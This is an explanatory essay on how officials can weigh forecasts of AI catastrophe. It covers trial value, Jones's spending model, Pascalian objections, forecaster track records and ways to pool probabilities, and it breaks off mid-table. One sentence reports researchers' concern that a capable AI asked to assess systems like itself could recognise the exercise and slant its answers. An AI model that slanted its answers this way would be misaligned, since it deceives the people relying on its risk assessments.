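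Sixty-five of the forecasters answered again after learning the results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the range of answers narrowed considerably, although the forecasters had also seen one another's predictions by then. Their median estimate was 0.7% if a repeat trial were to find that LLMs made novices five times as likely to succeed.

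A trial like this is worth paying for only if its result could change a decision. Suppose a screening programme costs $2 billion a year and would halve the annual risk of an outbreak that costs $1 trillion. If the risk is 0.3%, the programme saves $1.5 billion a year on average, so the government should turn it down. Now suppose officials can commission a trial first. They think there is a 20% chance that it will raise their risk estimate to 0.7%, and an 80% chance that it will lower it to 0.2%. (These average out at 0.3%, because officials who expected the trial to raise their estimate on average should raise it now.) At 0.7%, the programme would save $3.5 billion a year, which is $1.5 billion more than it costs. A 20% chance of gaining $1.5 billion a year is worth $0.3 billion a year, so the government could sensibly spend up to that much on the trial.

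If the same programme costs only $1 billion, it is worth adopting immediately because its expected gain is $0.5 billion a year. It would still break even after a reassuring trial. Since no result could improve the decision, the trial has no value in making it, and waiting for the trial forgoes an expected $0.5 billion a year. An official who says she needs more evidence should be able to name a result that would change her mind.

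Evidence about AI also goes out of date. Active Site tested models from the summer of 2025, and developers have released much more capable ones since. If a trial takes a year to organise, officials may get results about a system that nobody uses any more.

The economics paper *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies the same trade-off for whole technologies. It distinguishes learning by waiting, as time reveals a technology's dangers, from learning by doing, as people scale it up. Waiting delays the benefits, while scaling up may create a danger that nobody can reverse. Going slowly therefore has an option value, because society can still stop if evidence of danger emerges. In the paper's model, the policy with the best worst-case result is a cap on how fast a company can scale up, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in.

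The case for delay weakens if people learn about harms mainly through use. Gans, in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, finds that learning by doing generally favours faster adoption because problems come to light sooner, and that the case for speed is stronger when society can reverse course. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a society that learns about the risks over time and find that the best adoption path is gradual. Both results depend on how people learn and what they can undo, so they conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 for every user in June 2026 because the model ran on computers it controlled. No company can switch off a model that people have already downloaded, so there is more to gain from waiting before such a release.

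A delay also has to give safety research enough time to reduce the risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power between customers, more capable models and safety research. The regulator wants to keep the risk of catastrophe below a monthly ceiling of roughly 1%, without delaying development by more than a year, in case a rival catches up. To stay under the ceiling, safety research has to halve the risk almost six times. With all the company's computing power on safety, each halving takes about 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both the risk ceiling and the limit on delay.

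In this scenario, full-speed development carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. A company that does its safety research first and then resumes development can cut this to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value they would get from AI over five years. The inputs are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that is unusually worried about AI, so the percentages are illustrations and matter less than how a slowdown affects risk. Existing models still pose a risk during a slowdown, so if safety research is unproductive, the extra months can add more danger than they remove.

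### Jones's estimate of how much to spend

Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks how much a society should spend to reduce the chance that AI kills everyone. He roughly estimates that Covid-19 killed about 0.3% of the people it infected or threatened, and Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response. He suggests that a similar effort could be worthwhile for AI if the risk is at least as large, though he accepts that nobody showed 4% was the right amount for Covid.

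His model has a single extinction risk that arrives after ten years. In the baseline case the risk is 1%, and spending can remove at most half of it. A sum equal to a full year's GDP removes half of that removable part, and each further year's GDP removes half of what is left. After spending n years' worth of GDP, the remaining risk is therefore:

0.5% + 0.5% × (1/2)^n

Jones values a life at $10 million, or about 180 years of an average American's consumption, and gives no weight to future generations. He then applies the break-even rule to each dollar in turn, to find the share of GDP to spend on prevention. At that share, one more dollar of prevention is worth the same as one more dollar of consumption.

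| Change from the baseline | Best yearly spending, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None (1% risk) | 15.8% |
| 2% risk | 23.2% |
| 0.5% risk | 8.3% |
| 0.1% risk | 0% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk, not half | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Future people count, as a group the size of today's population | 29.5% |

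The answer depends heavily on the probability. Jones also ran ten million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, including risks from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations. In those, the risk was low, the spending was ineffective, or both.

However, the baseline result seems to conflict with the break-even rule. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years would cost about $134,000 per American, using Jones's figure of $85,000 for GDP per person. It would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth only $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. The mismatch seems to come from the units. The March 2025 version of the model appears to weigh a decade's spending against a value of life that Jones measures in single years of consumption. With both in the same units, the baseline case would justify no spending at all, because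 a year's GDP would buy too little reduction in risk.

Jones's more modest claim holds up better. In his published chapter, he still argues that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most of the cases he considers. That would cost about $8,500 per person over ten years, so to be worthwhile it would have to lower the risk by 0.085 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.915%. A well-chosen programme might do that, but nobody has measured what safety spending achieves, and Jones's effectiveness figures are only illustrative.

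The model's setup is also open to objections. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) criticises Jones's work for assuming that a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals would harm people, without examining its incentives to do so. The model also treats the development of AI as given and covers only how much to spend on safety. In an earlier paper, Jones considered whether to develop AI at all, and found that fairly large risks can be worth taking if it also makes people live longer.

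### The objection from tiny probabilities

If a loss is large enough, the break-even rule can justify almost any measure to prevent it. At $10 million a life, the deaths of all eight billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion. A measure costing $1 billion would then pay for itself if it lowered the chance of extinction by one in 80 million. Nobody can detect a reduction that small, so anyone who described a frightening enough danger could use the rule to demand the money. Philosophers call such reasoning Pascalian, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it rational to believe in God.

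Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object to the larger numbers too. They argue that estimates of extinction risk from AI rest on neither past cases nor a tested theory, and that a forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't make them reliable. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who is identical except that she never goes below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better. So a forecaster could report a one-in-a-million risk as 1% without anyone noticing. In Jones's model, a much smaller error, from 0.1% to 1%, raises the best level of spending from zero to 15.8% of GDP.

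They also argue on political grounds that a government that restricts what people may do owes those people reasons they can examine, and that "a forecaster said 3%" isn't such a reason. This argument is strongest against measures that heavily burden particular groups, such as a ban on publishing open models.

One reply is that the probabilities in dispute aren't tiny. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* argues that people can reason well about a risk of one in 1,000, and that Pascalian probabilities are nearer one in ten billion. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* similarly holds that people cope tolerably with one in 10,000 but not with probabilities around one in a billion. This answers the charge for the level of risk. But the break-even rule depends on how much a policy reduces the risk, and a single regulation in one country might lower a 1% risk by an amount too small to estimate.

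In reply, Shulman and Thornley accept that arguments from the vast number of future people go too far, since they would justify extreme sacrifices that a democratic government can't impose on the present generation. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which counts what today's citizens would gain, already supports much more spending on catastrophic risks. It also limits that spending, because citizens will give up only so much for a small improvement in their own safety. That is why spending in Jones's model falls to zero at a risk of 0.1%.

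Neither reply supplies the evidence that Narayanan and Kapoor want. But an official who refuses to use any probability still has to decide. If she rejects a measure because of its cost, she is in effect assuming that it would lower the probability of the loss by less than C/L. For a $50 million testing programme and a $100 billion loss, that is a reduction of less than one in 2,000. She could defend that programme in public without endorsing anyone's forecast of extinction, but for a programme costing 15.8% of GDP she would need a probability that she could justify.

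## Checking whether a forecast is reliable

Before an official uses a probability in a calculation, her analyst should check how reliable it is. How accurate it has to be depends on its use. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, point out that weighing a policy's costs against its benefits requires a fairly accurate probability, while deciding which of two dangers to tackle first requires knowing only which is more likely. So a forecast that fails one of the checks below may still deserve some weight.

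### What event, date and conditions the number refers to

On Metaculus, more than 1,300 people together gave a 96% chance that machines would reach "intelligence parity" with humans before 2040. The question's rules defined parity as performance on graduate exams in maths, physics and computer science. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the 96% on that definition, but think it is too weak to mean much for policy, since exam results don't even show whether AI can replace workers.

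Forecasters in different professions also tend to predict different stages of the same development. Sarma and colleagues note that computer scientists usually forecast when a capability will first exist, while economists usually forecast when it will change the economy. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

The analyst should then ask whether the forecast assumes that people will try to prevent the harm. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gave the example of an asteroid. If everyone is sure that a space agency would deflect it, the forecast chance of an impact is about zero, even though someone still has to pay for the deflection. For AI, it is hard even to describe a world without prevention, because companies work on controlling their systems as part of making a usable product.

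The form of a question can also greatly change the answers. In a survey of 912 American college graduates, the median chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 was 2% when people answered in percentages. In a follow-up, the researchers first gave examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked people to fill in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal attributes the gap to anchoring, people's tendency to guess closer to numbers they have just seen. Experts with settled views are probably harder to sway, but the survey didn't test them.

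### Data, theory or judgement

Car insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accident records of similar drivers. Statisticians call such a set of past cases a reference class. Choosing a different reference class might change the estimate by 20%, but the estimate would still be good enough for setting a premium.

Even when data are plentiful, a forecast may extend far beyond them. Researchers who studied more than 13,000 terrorist attacks found that the number of deaths follows a regular pattern, with larger attacks becoming rarer at a steady rate. titotal extended the pattern to an attack that kills everyone and got a probability of 3 in a billion over 50 years, then explained why nobody should believe that figure. The pattern holds over a thousandfold range of death tolls, but the estimate assumes that it continues over a further ten-millionfold range. If attacks in that further range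 become rarer even very slightly faster than the pattern predicts, the true probability could be a thousand times lower.

AI forecasters have much less evidence to use. Benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) show whether a capability exists, but they are a poor guide to how often people will use it to do harm. Jackson and colleagues add that public records of software vulnerabilities usually don't note whether AI played a part. They also expect comparisons to get harder, because attackers increasingly use AI routinely and there will be fewer attacks without it. Most probabilities of AI harm therefore rest largely on somebody's judgement, so that person's track record matters a lot.

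### The forecaster's record and the 2022 tournament

A forecaster's track record helps only if the earlier questions resembled the present one. Someone who predicts elections accurately hasn't shown that she can forecast AI disasters. It is also unclear whether people who forecast well over short periods do so over long ones. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* cites a literature review by Luke Muehlhauser, who found no good data on this question.

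The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tried to supply some. From June to October 2022, its superforecasters and subject experts answered questions about human extinction by 2100 alongside others that would resolve within a few years. Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, so the organisers offered bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive reasons and accurately predicted one another's forecasts. These were the median answers on the long-term risks:

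| Probability by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

Individual forecasts differed much more than the medians did. A quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction from AI at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Three-quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less.

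Some of the disagreement, which months of discussion barely reduced, may have had little to do with AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that participants who gave high probabilities for AI disasters also tended to give high ones for nuclear war and engineered diseases, which suggests that people differ in how dangerous they think the world is generally. The experts also weren't a neutral sample. Commenters on the announcement pointed out that about 42% of them had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement worry about AI. About half the experts dropped out before the end.

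By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Four concerned AI benchmarks or contests, and on all four AI did better than most participants had expected. Superforecasters had given the four actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. In July 2025, for example, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. But both groups overestimated progress in green technology, expecting much cheaper hydrogen from renewable electricity by 2024 and far more machinery for removing carbon dioxide from the air.

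Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The median of everyone's answers was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's. But individuals failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing changes and another that assumes the present trend continues. The rules had an advantage, since many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Still, an analyst can reasonably ask any forecaster whether she does better than simply extending the present trend.

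Short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risk, and this is the most important result for an official. The best forecasters were not clearly more or less worried than the rest, so the scores don't help her choose between the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%. The surprises about AI progress don't settle that choice either, because someone can underestimate how quickly AI improves and still be right about how dangerous it is, and four results from one fast-moving field are a small sample. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030.

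### How far the answer moves when the assumptions change

In the invented attack from the first section, probabilities of 10%, 50% and 20% were multiplied to give a yearly risk of 1%. Suppose the analyst thinks each probability could be anywhere from half to double the stated figure. The risk could then be anywhere from 0.125% to 8%, which is a 64-fold range. She wouldn't see that range if she received only the final 1%.

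Multiplying the probabilities of several steps also gives the wrong answer if the forecaster treats connected steps as independent. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He reasoned that Trump had to survive six stages with a 50% chance at each, or 1.6% overall. Trump won the nomination, and titotal thinks Silver's most likely mistake was to ignore how the stages were connected. A candidate who survives one stage is probably strong enough to survive the next. If Trump's chance had been 50% at the first stage and 80% at each of the other five, his overall chance would have been 16%.

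AI risk models can contain the same error. A system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it, yet Jackson and colleagues report that most current models treat such related probabilities as independent. Correcting this takes a lot of work, because a model with five inputs has ten pairs that might be connected, and one with ten inputs has 45. Experts at their workshop doubted that more detail would help while the data are so poor.

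A model can also leave out most of the ways that things could go wrong. For this reason, Jackson and colleagues conclude that many current methods may in effect give only a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound can't show an official that an AI system is safe enough to release, but it can help her compare two safeguards. Sometimes she only needs to know which safeguard prevents more damage, and two models may give the same answer to that even if their estimates of the expected damage are very different.

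Modelers usually validate a model by comparing its predictions with what happened, as insurers compare flood models with flood records. Nobody can do this for AI catastrophes, and waiting for one to happen would defeat the purpose of the models. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing a model's individual steps instead. For example, forecasters predicted a 27% success rate for novices with LLMs, but the Active Site trial found a rate of 5.2%. Anyone who had used the forecast in a risk model could have corrected it before any epidemic occurred.

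Models of when AGI will arrive have had little independent testing. Nobody has systematically replicated Cotra's biological anchors model or Tom Davidson's influential model of how quickly AI could speed up AI research. Sarma and colleagues did find that modest changes to the biological anchors model's assumptions about the brain can move its dates by decades. An analysis of 95 informal predictions of when AGI would arrive found that experts' dates were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from earlier predictions that had already failed.

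Sarma and colleagues conclude that some kinds of evidence about timelines are much more robust than others:

| Evidence | Robustness | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in the computing power used for training | High | More computing power doesn't guarantee more capability |
| Investment in AI | High | Investors can be wrong together |
| The general shift towards earlier dates | High | Definitions vary and groups of forecasters are biased |
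| Steady gains from larger models and more data | Medium | Assumes that today's methods keep working |
| Specific dates for AGI | Low | No track record, and very sensitive to assumptions |
| Forecasts of economic effects | Low | No agreement on how fast businesses will adopt AI |

"Robust" here means that the evidence is consistent and comes from independent sources, but such evidence may not predict a particular date. These ratings give an official good reason to prepare for AGI arriving sooner than most experts expected five years ago, but little reason to plan around 2030 or 2033. Forecasters move their own dates by years at a time, as *AI 2027*'s lead author did in late 2025.

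### Shared sources and interests

Five reports that each give a 5% risk may all rely on the same original estimate. titotal imagines a prominent thinker who guesses 5% for some new danger. Others defer to that figure, and it soon looks like a consensus, but if the first guess had been 0.1%, the consensus might have settled there instead. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the tournament's published medians to influence later forecasts in the same way. An analyst can check for this by tracing each number to its source and counting the separate sources.

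Forecasts by AI models need the same care. LLMs learn from what people have written, so a model that agrees with human experts may partly be repeating them. Jackson and colleagues also worry that it is circular to have an AI system estimate the danger of systems like itself, since a more capable system might detect the purpose of the exercise and slant its answers.

This problem casts some doubt on the high rating for the shift towards earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues value this shift because surveys, markets and models all moved in the same direction. But they acknowledge that forecasters and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, and that the companies spending most on AI often make the boldest claims about it. Those claims attract money, which then seems to confirm them.

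A forecaster's interests can bias a forecast in either direction. An AI company may gain investors by predicting very powerful systems soon, and avoid regulation by putting a low probability on harm. A safety researcher would like to believe that her field matters. Openness and outside checks are more valuable when a forecaster has such an interest, though the interest doesn't make the forecast wrong. OpenAI, for example, paid for the development of FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced a model's score.

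Researchers who assess forecasts have interests too. Jackson and colleagues compare two methods of modelling AI risk that members of their team had helped to develop. Sarma and colleagues at RAND used LLMs from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to write most of the first draft of their report, then checked it and found no consistent slant. Both teams disclosed enough for readers to judge for themselves.

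### The argument that extinction forecasts fail

Narayanan and Kapoor, of Princeton University, argued in 2024 that forecasts of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to use in policy. If they are right, these forecasts fail most of the checks above, and better methods are unlikely to help soon. Their argument has four premises.

The first problem is that there are no comparable past events. People have proposed the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. None of these helps with the main unknowns, which are how likely anyone is to build a superintelligent AI and how likely they are to lose control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that every event is unique to some degree, but they consider this one far more so than wars or the collapse of states.

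The second premise is that no theory can replace the missing cases for AI, whereas one can for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use them to work out how often large ones should occur. Data from nuclear tests help to show how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. The nearest equivalent for AI is a comparison of computers with the human brain. At best, it suggests when powerful AI might arrive, but not whether people could control it. Forecasters therefore have to rely on judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons that tournament participants gave for their forecasts and found the same kind of speculation that anyone might offer.

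The third premise is that nobody can measure a forecaster's skill at judging very rare events. The figure of a hundred million forecasts comes from comparing two forecasters under logarithmic scoring, where the score on each question is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. One forecaster always gives the true probability. The other does the same, except that she never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, their forecasts differ on one question in a hundred. The first forecaster scores about 0.0025 points better on those questions on average, or 0.000025 points better over all questions. Luck moves the score on a single question by about 0.3 points, and its effect on the average shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. It therefore takes more than a hundred million questions for the effect of luck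 to fall below the difference in skill. Under the Brier score, which uses the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, it takes about a trillion.

The arithmetic is right, but the test is unusually weak. In the thought experiment the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck affects each of them separately. If they answered the same questions, their scores would be identical on 99% of them, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough to tell the forecasters apart. It is easier still to look only at the second forecaster's 1% forecasts. If she has made 2,000 of them, about 20 of the events should happen, but only about ten will, because the true probabilities average 0.5%. If her forecasts were accurate, chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in a hundred. So an analyst could detect the habit with a few thousand resolved questions about unlikely events.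 The analyst still couldn't assume that a forecaster who passed was also right about AI, which is the argument's first premise.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a related worry that scoring rules reward high estimates. Under logarithmic scoring, a forecaster who gives an event no chance gets an infinite penalty if it happens. Someone who can't decide between 0.01% and 1% gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 0.5%, which is 50 times the lower figure. But the average is also the right figure to use in the break-even rule, because the expected loss depends on it. It misleads an official only if she mistakes it for the value the forecaster thinks most likely.

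The fourth premise, a political one, is that a government owes reasons to the people it restricts. Narayanan and Kapoor base it on the principle that a liberal democracy shouldn't limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. For the same reason, they discuss at length why forecasts might be too high and set aside why they might be too low, since people use the high ones to argue for restrictions.

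The conclusion is narrower than the essay's title suggests. The fourth premise applies to coercion, and paying for more safety tests coerces hardly anyone. The essay also raises no objection to companies using such forecasts, or to governments using forecasts of milestones such as AI's effects on jobs, where forecasters can build a track record.

### Replies to the argument

One reply is that people can see disagreements in numbers that they would miss in words. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this to show how differently people read the same number, since they would call someone an optimist only if the figure were about a thousand times lower. But if Khan had said only that she was optimistic, nobody would have known she meant a 15% chance of doom.

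Officials who refuse to make a forecast still rely on forecasts when they make decisions. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, who helped to run the tournament, argues that decision-makers who think about complex problems already rely on implicit forecasts, their own or other people's. Nobody can check a forecast that stays implicit, which is a good reason to write a number down, but writing it down doesn't make it accurate. Rowe and Beard warn that an overconfident estimate can lead to a worse outcome than no estimate.

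The strongest reply is that uncertainty also counts against confident inaction. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase the risk of extinction. A reader objected that this is also a forecast about an unprecedented event, and that if such forecasts are unreliable, theirs is too. Rowe and Beard make a similar point about nuclear war. One study put the yearly chance of an accidental war between the United States and Russia between 0.001% and 7%. The high upper end of that range is a reason to give the risk more attention, though officials may be tempted to dismiss such a wide range as ignorance.

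Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict other people. This is a strong argument against banning open models, but a much weaker one against a testing programme. In a 2024 essay, they advised governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The same reader reasonably asked whether those policies should also have to work if the risk is high.

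The two set out their wider position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Sarma and colleagues cite it in their 2026 report for the view that even very capable AI may change the economy slowly, because organisations need time to adjust, robots and factories take time to build, and regulators, workers or the public may resist. The policy advice in *AI as Normal Technology* centres on resilience, meaning society's ability to cope with harms it didn't foresee. An official could start building resilience without accepting anyone's estimate of the probability of extinction. To decide what to make resilient first, though, she would still need some idea of which harms are likely.

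## Deciding how much weight to give a doubted forecast

Few AI risk forecasts would pass all of these checks. An official can still learn from a forecast she only half trusts, but she has to decide how much to change her own estimate in response.

### A forecast as evidence

Decision analysts treat an expert's probability as evidence about an event, much as a doctor treats a test result as evidence about a disease. *Decision Analysis Expert Use* (Morris, 1974) gave an early theory of how to do this. The decision-maker starts with her own probability, sets out what she knows about the expert, and then applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

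A warning is strong evidence if the expert would be much more likely to give it when a disaster is coming than when one isn't. Suppose an official gives a disaster a 1% chance, which is odds of 1 to 99. An expert warns of 90% of the disasters that happen, but also warns in 30% of the cases where nothing happens. Her warning is three times as likely if the disaster is coming, so the odds rise to 3 to 99, and the probability to 2.9%. If she warned in 30% of cases whether or not a disaster was coming, her warning would leave the estimate at 1%.

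An official who knows a forecaster's bias should correct for it rather than give the forecast less weight. If events the forecaster rated 10% likely have happened 4% of the time, the official should read the next 10% forecast as about 4%, and can then trust it as much as any other 4% forecast.

The expert's information also has to be new to the official. If she formed her own view by reading LEAP's results, a forecast from an AI model that learned from the same arguments adds little. In *Combining Expert Judgments*, a follow-up from 1977, Morris proposed that a decision-maker multiply a well-calibrated expert's probabilities by her own, then rescale the results to add up to 100%. *Calibration and the Aggregation of Probabilities*, a reply from 1986, objected that this rule gives her no way to allow for overlap between her view and the expert's.

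Even without any overlap, the result depends on where both people started. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, show how to correct for a shared starting point when two reports rest on independent evidence. Applying their formula to an official who thinks 1% and a risk model that gives 10% produces these results:

| Shared starting probability | Combined probability |
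|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 2.1% |
| 1% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 53% |

How to combine an official's estimate of 1% with a model's estimate of 10% depends on the probability both started from. If both started at 50%, each estimate reflects strong evidence of safety, and the combined probability is below either figure. If both started at 1%, the official's estimate adds no evidence, so she should adopt the model's 10%. If both started at 0.1%, the estimates reflect separate evidence of danger, and the combined probability is far above either figure. People seldom agree on a starting point for AI catastrophes, and the evidence is rarely independent, so an official will usually need a cruder method.

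### Weight on advice

A cruder method is to move part of the way towards the forecast. The weight on advice is the share of the distance that a person moves:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it. Psychologists use the formula to measure how people respond to advice, but an official can also choose a weight and use it to work out what her final estimate should be.

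For some quantities, the best weight can be calculated. If a person and her adviser make independent, unbiased estimates of a distance, she gets the most accurate combined estimate by giving the adviser's estimate a weight equal to her own error variance (her average squared error) divided by the sum of both variances. If her variance is three times the adviser's, that weight is 0.75. Nobody knows the error variances of forecasts of AI catastrophe, so officials have to judge how much weight to give them.

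Suppose the official who thinks 1% gives the model's 10% a weight of 0.3. A simple average of the probabilities gives:

1% + 0.3 × (10% − 1%) = 3.7%

She could average the log-odds instead. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 1% is odds of 1/99 and 10% is odds of 1/9. Log-odds are the logarithms of these. On this scale, going from 1% to 10% is about as large a step as going from 0.1% to 1%, because both multiply the odds by roughly ten. The calculation is:

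0.7 × ln(1/99) + 0.3 × ln(1/9) = −3.876

Converting back gives odds of 0.0207, or a probability of about 2.0%.

Now suppose a measure would remove the whole risk, and its break-even probability is 3%. The official should adopt it if she averages probabilities and reject it if she averages log-odds, although she trusts the model equally in both cases. Tammet and colleagues prove that with equal weights the two methods always give results on the same side of 50%, so they can look interchangeable to someone who only asks whether an event is more likely than not. But decisions about catastrophes usually depend on much lower probabilities.

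The official may not need an exact weight. Her combined estimate passes the 3% break-even probability once the model's weight exceeds 0.22 with a simple average, or 0.47 with log-odds, so the choice of method affects the decision only if the weight is between those values. The weight wouldn't matter at all if the break-even probability were 15%, because even full trust in the model wouldn't justify the measure, or if it were 0.5%, because her own estimate of 1% would already be enough.

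### Which average fits the doubt

According to Tammet and colleagues, averaging probabilities is correct when one of several descriptions of the world applies and nobody knows which. Their example is a question about "Cambridge". If the chance of a yes is 30% for the English city and 80% for the one in Massachusetts, and the two readings are equally likely, the overall chance is 55%.

An official who doubts a risk model often thinks that either it describes the danger roughly correctly or she should go back to her own estimate of 1%. In that case, her weight of 0.3 is the chance that the model is right, and 3.7% is the correct answer.

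The same reasoning applies to reassuring forecasts. Someone who distrusts a very low estimate of risk should usually raise it. *Probing the Improbable* (2008), which examines safety reports on particle physics experiments, points out that a risk assessment gives the probability of a disaster only assuming that its main argument is correct. Suppose a company puts the risk from its product at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, in which case the risk would be 1%. The total risk is then about one in 100,000, which is ten thousand times the company's figure.

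The case for averaging log-odds is mostly practical. Tammet and colleagues find that an equal-weight average of log-odds is exactly right when both sources are so overconfident that they report log-odds twice as large as their evidence justifies. Readers of the essay *Average probabilities, not log odds*, which argues for the simple average, replied that averages of log-odds had consistently done better on Metaculus's yes-or-no questions. That result comes from ordinary questions and may not carry over to catastrophes.

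Averaging log-odds can also produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. In the essay's example, three experts forecast three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the others. Averaging their log-odds gives each outcome about 32.5%, for a total of about 97%.

Extreme forecasts distort both methods. If an adviser with a weight of 0.3 claims that a risk is one in a billion, a simple average lowers the official's 1% estimate to 0.7%, while a log-odds average lowers it to 0.008%. The simple average is more vulnerable to forecasts that are too high. One reader of the essay imagined nine people who put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth who puts it at one in ten. Their simple average is about one in 100, which would make the ticket seem well worth buying.

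The simple average is the better default for an official who doubts whether a model is right at all. She should still check whether a single high forecast accounts for most of that average and, if so, ask what that forecaster knows.

### Why distrust is not evidence of safety

The less weight an official gives a forecast, the closer she stays to her own earlier estimate. If she had put the risk at 1%, giving the forecast no weight leaves her estimate at 1%. It is easy to mistake a worthless forecast for evidence that there is no risk, and that mistake can be expensive. Suppose a $500 million measure would remove a 1% chance of losing $100 billion. By her own estimate, the measure prevents an expected loss of $1 billion, so it is worth adopting even if she ignores the forecast. If she learns that the model behind the forecast is badly built and concludes that there is no danger, she will wrongly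 reject the measure.

An official should lower her estimate of a risk in response to an expert's warning only if the expert is more likely to give that warning when no harm is coming than when it is. Very few bad forecasters are wrong in this way. A smoke alarm that goes off whenever someone makes toast is a poor guide to fires, but hearing it is no reason to think a fire is less likely.

A discredited forecast can still sometimes justify a lower estimate. If the official's 1% came partly from the same model, she should go back to what she thought before she saw it. If many capable researchers have looked hard for a danger for years and found only weak arguments, their failure is some evidence that the danger is small, but a single poor forecast doesn't provide such evidence.

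A warning with little data behind it can also be right. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after launch in 1986. Roger Boisjoly and other engineers had warned against launching, without large statistical trials to support them.

### Belief and Plausibility

Some officials have no earlier estimate worth going back to. For them, distrust of a forecast should leave more of the question open. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for CSET, offers a way to record this. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.)

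Lohn imagines having to estimate the chance of rolling a star on a six-sided die after seeing only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank.

- You know of only one star, so the evidence supports a star to the extent of 1/6. Lohn calls this **Belief**.
- Only two sides are certainly blank, so as many as four could have stars. The **Plausibility** of a star is 4/6.
- One in three of the sides you have seen has a star, so a reasonable **probability** is 1/3.

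The gap between Belief and Plausibility is the share of the question you know nothing about. Here it is 3/6, because you haven't seen three of the six sides.

For AI, Lohn writes an expert's view as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. An expert who gives a 20% chance and admits no ignorance has the triplet [0.2, 0.8, 0]. If an analyst considers this expert only 30% reliable, she multiplies the first two numbers by 0.3 and assigns the rest to ignorance:

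[0.2 × 0.3, 0.8 × 0.3, 1 − 0.3] = [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]

Belief in a catastrophe falls from 20% to 6%, while its plausibility rises from 20% to 76%, because discounting weakens the expert's reassurance as well as the warning. An official who multiplied 20% by 0.3 and called the risk 6% would miss the rise in plausibility.

The obvious objection is that the official still has to decide, and for that she needs a rule for the unknown 70%. The choice of rule can change the answer more than the expert did:

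| What the official assumes about the unknown 70% | Figure for the decision |
|---|---|
| None of it leads to catastrophe (Belief) | 6% |
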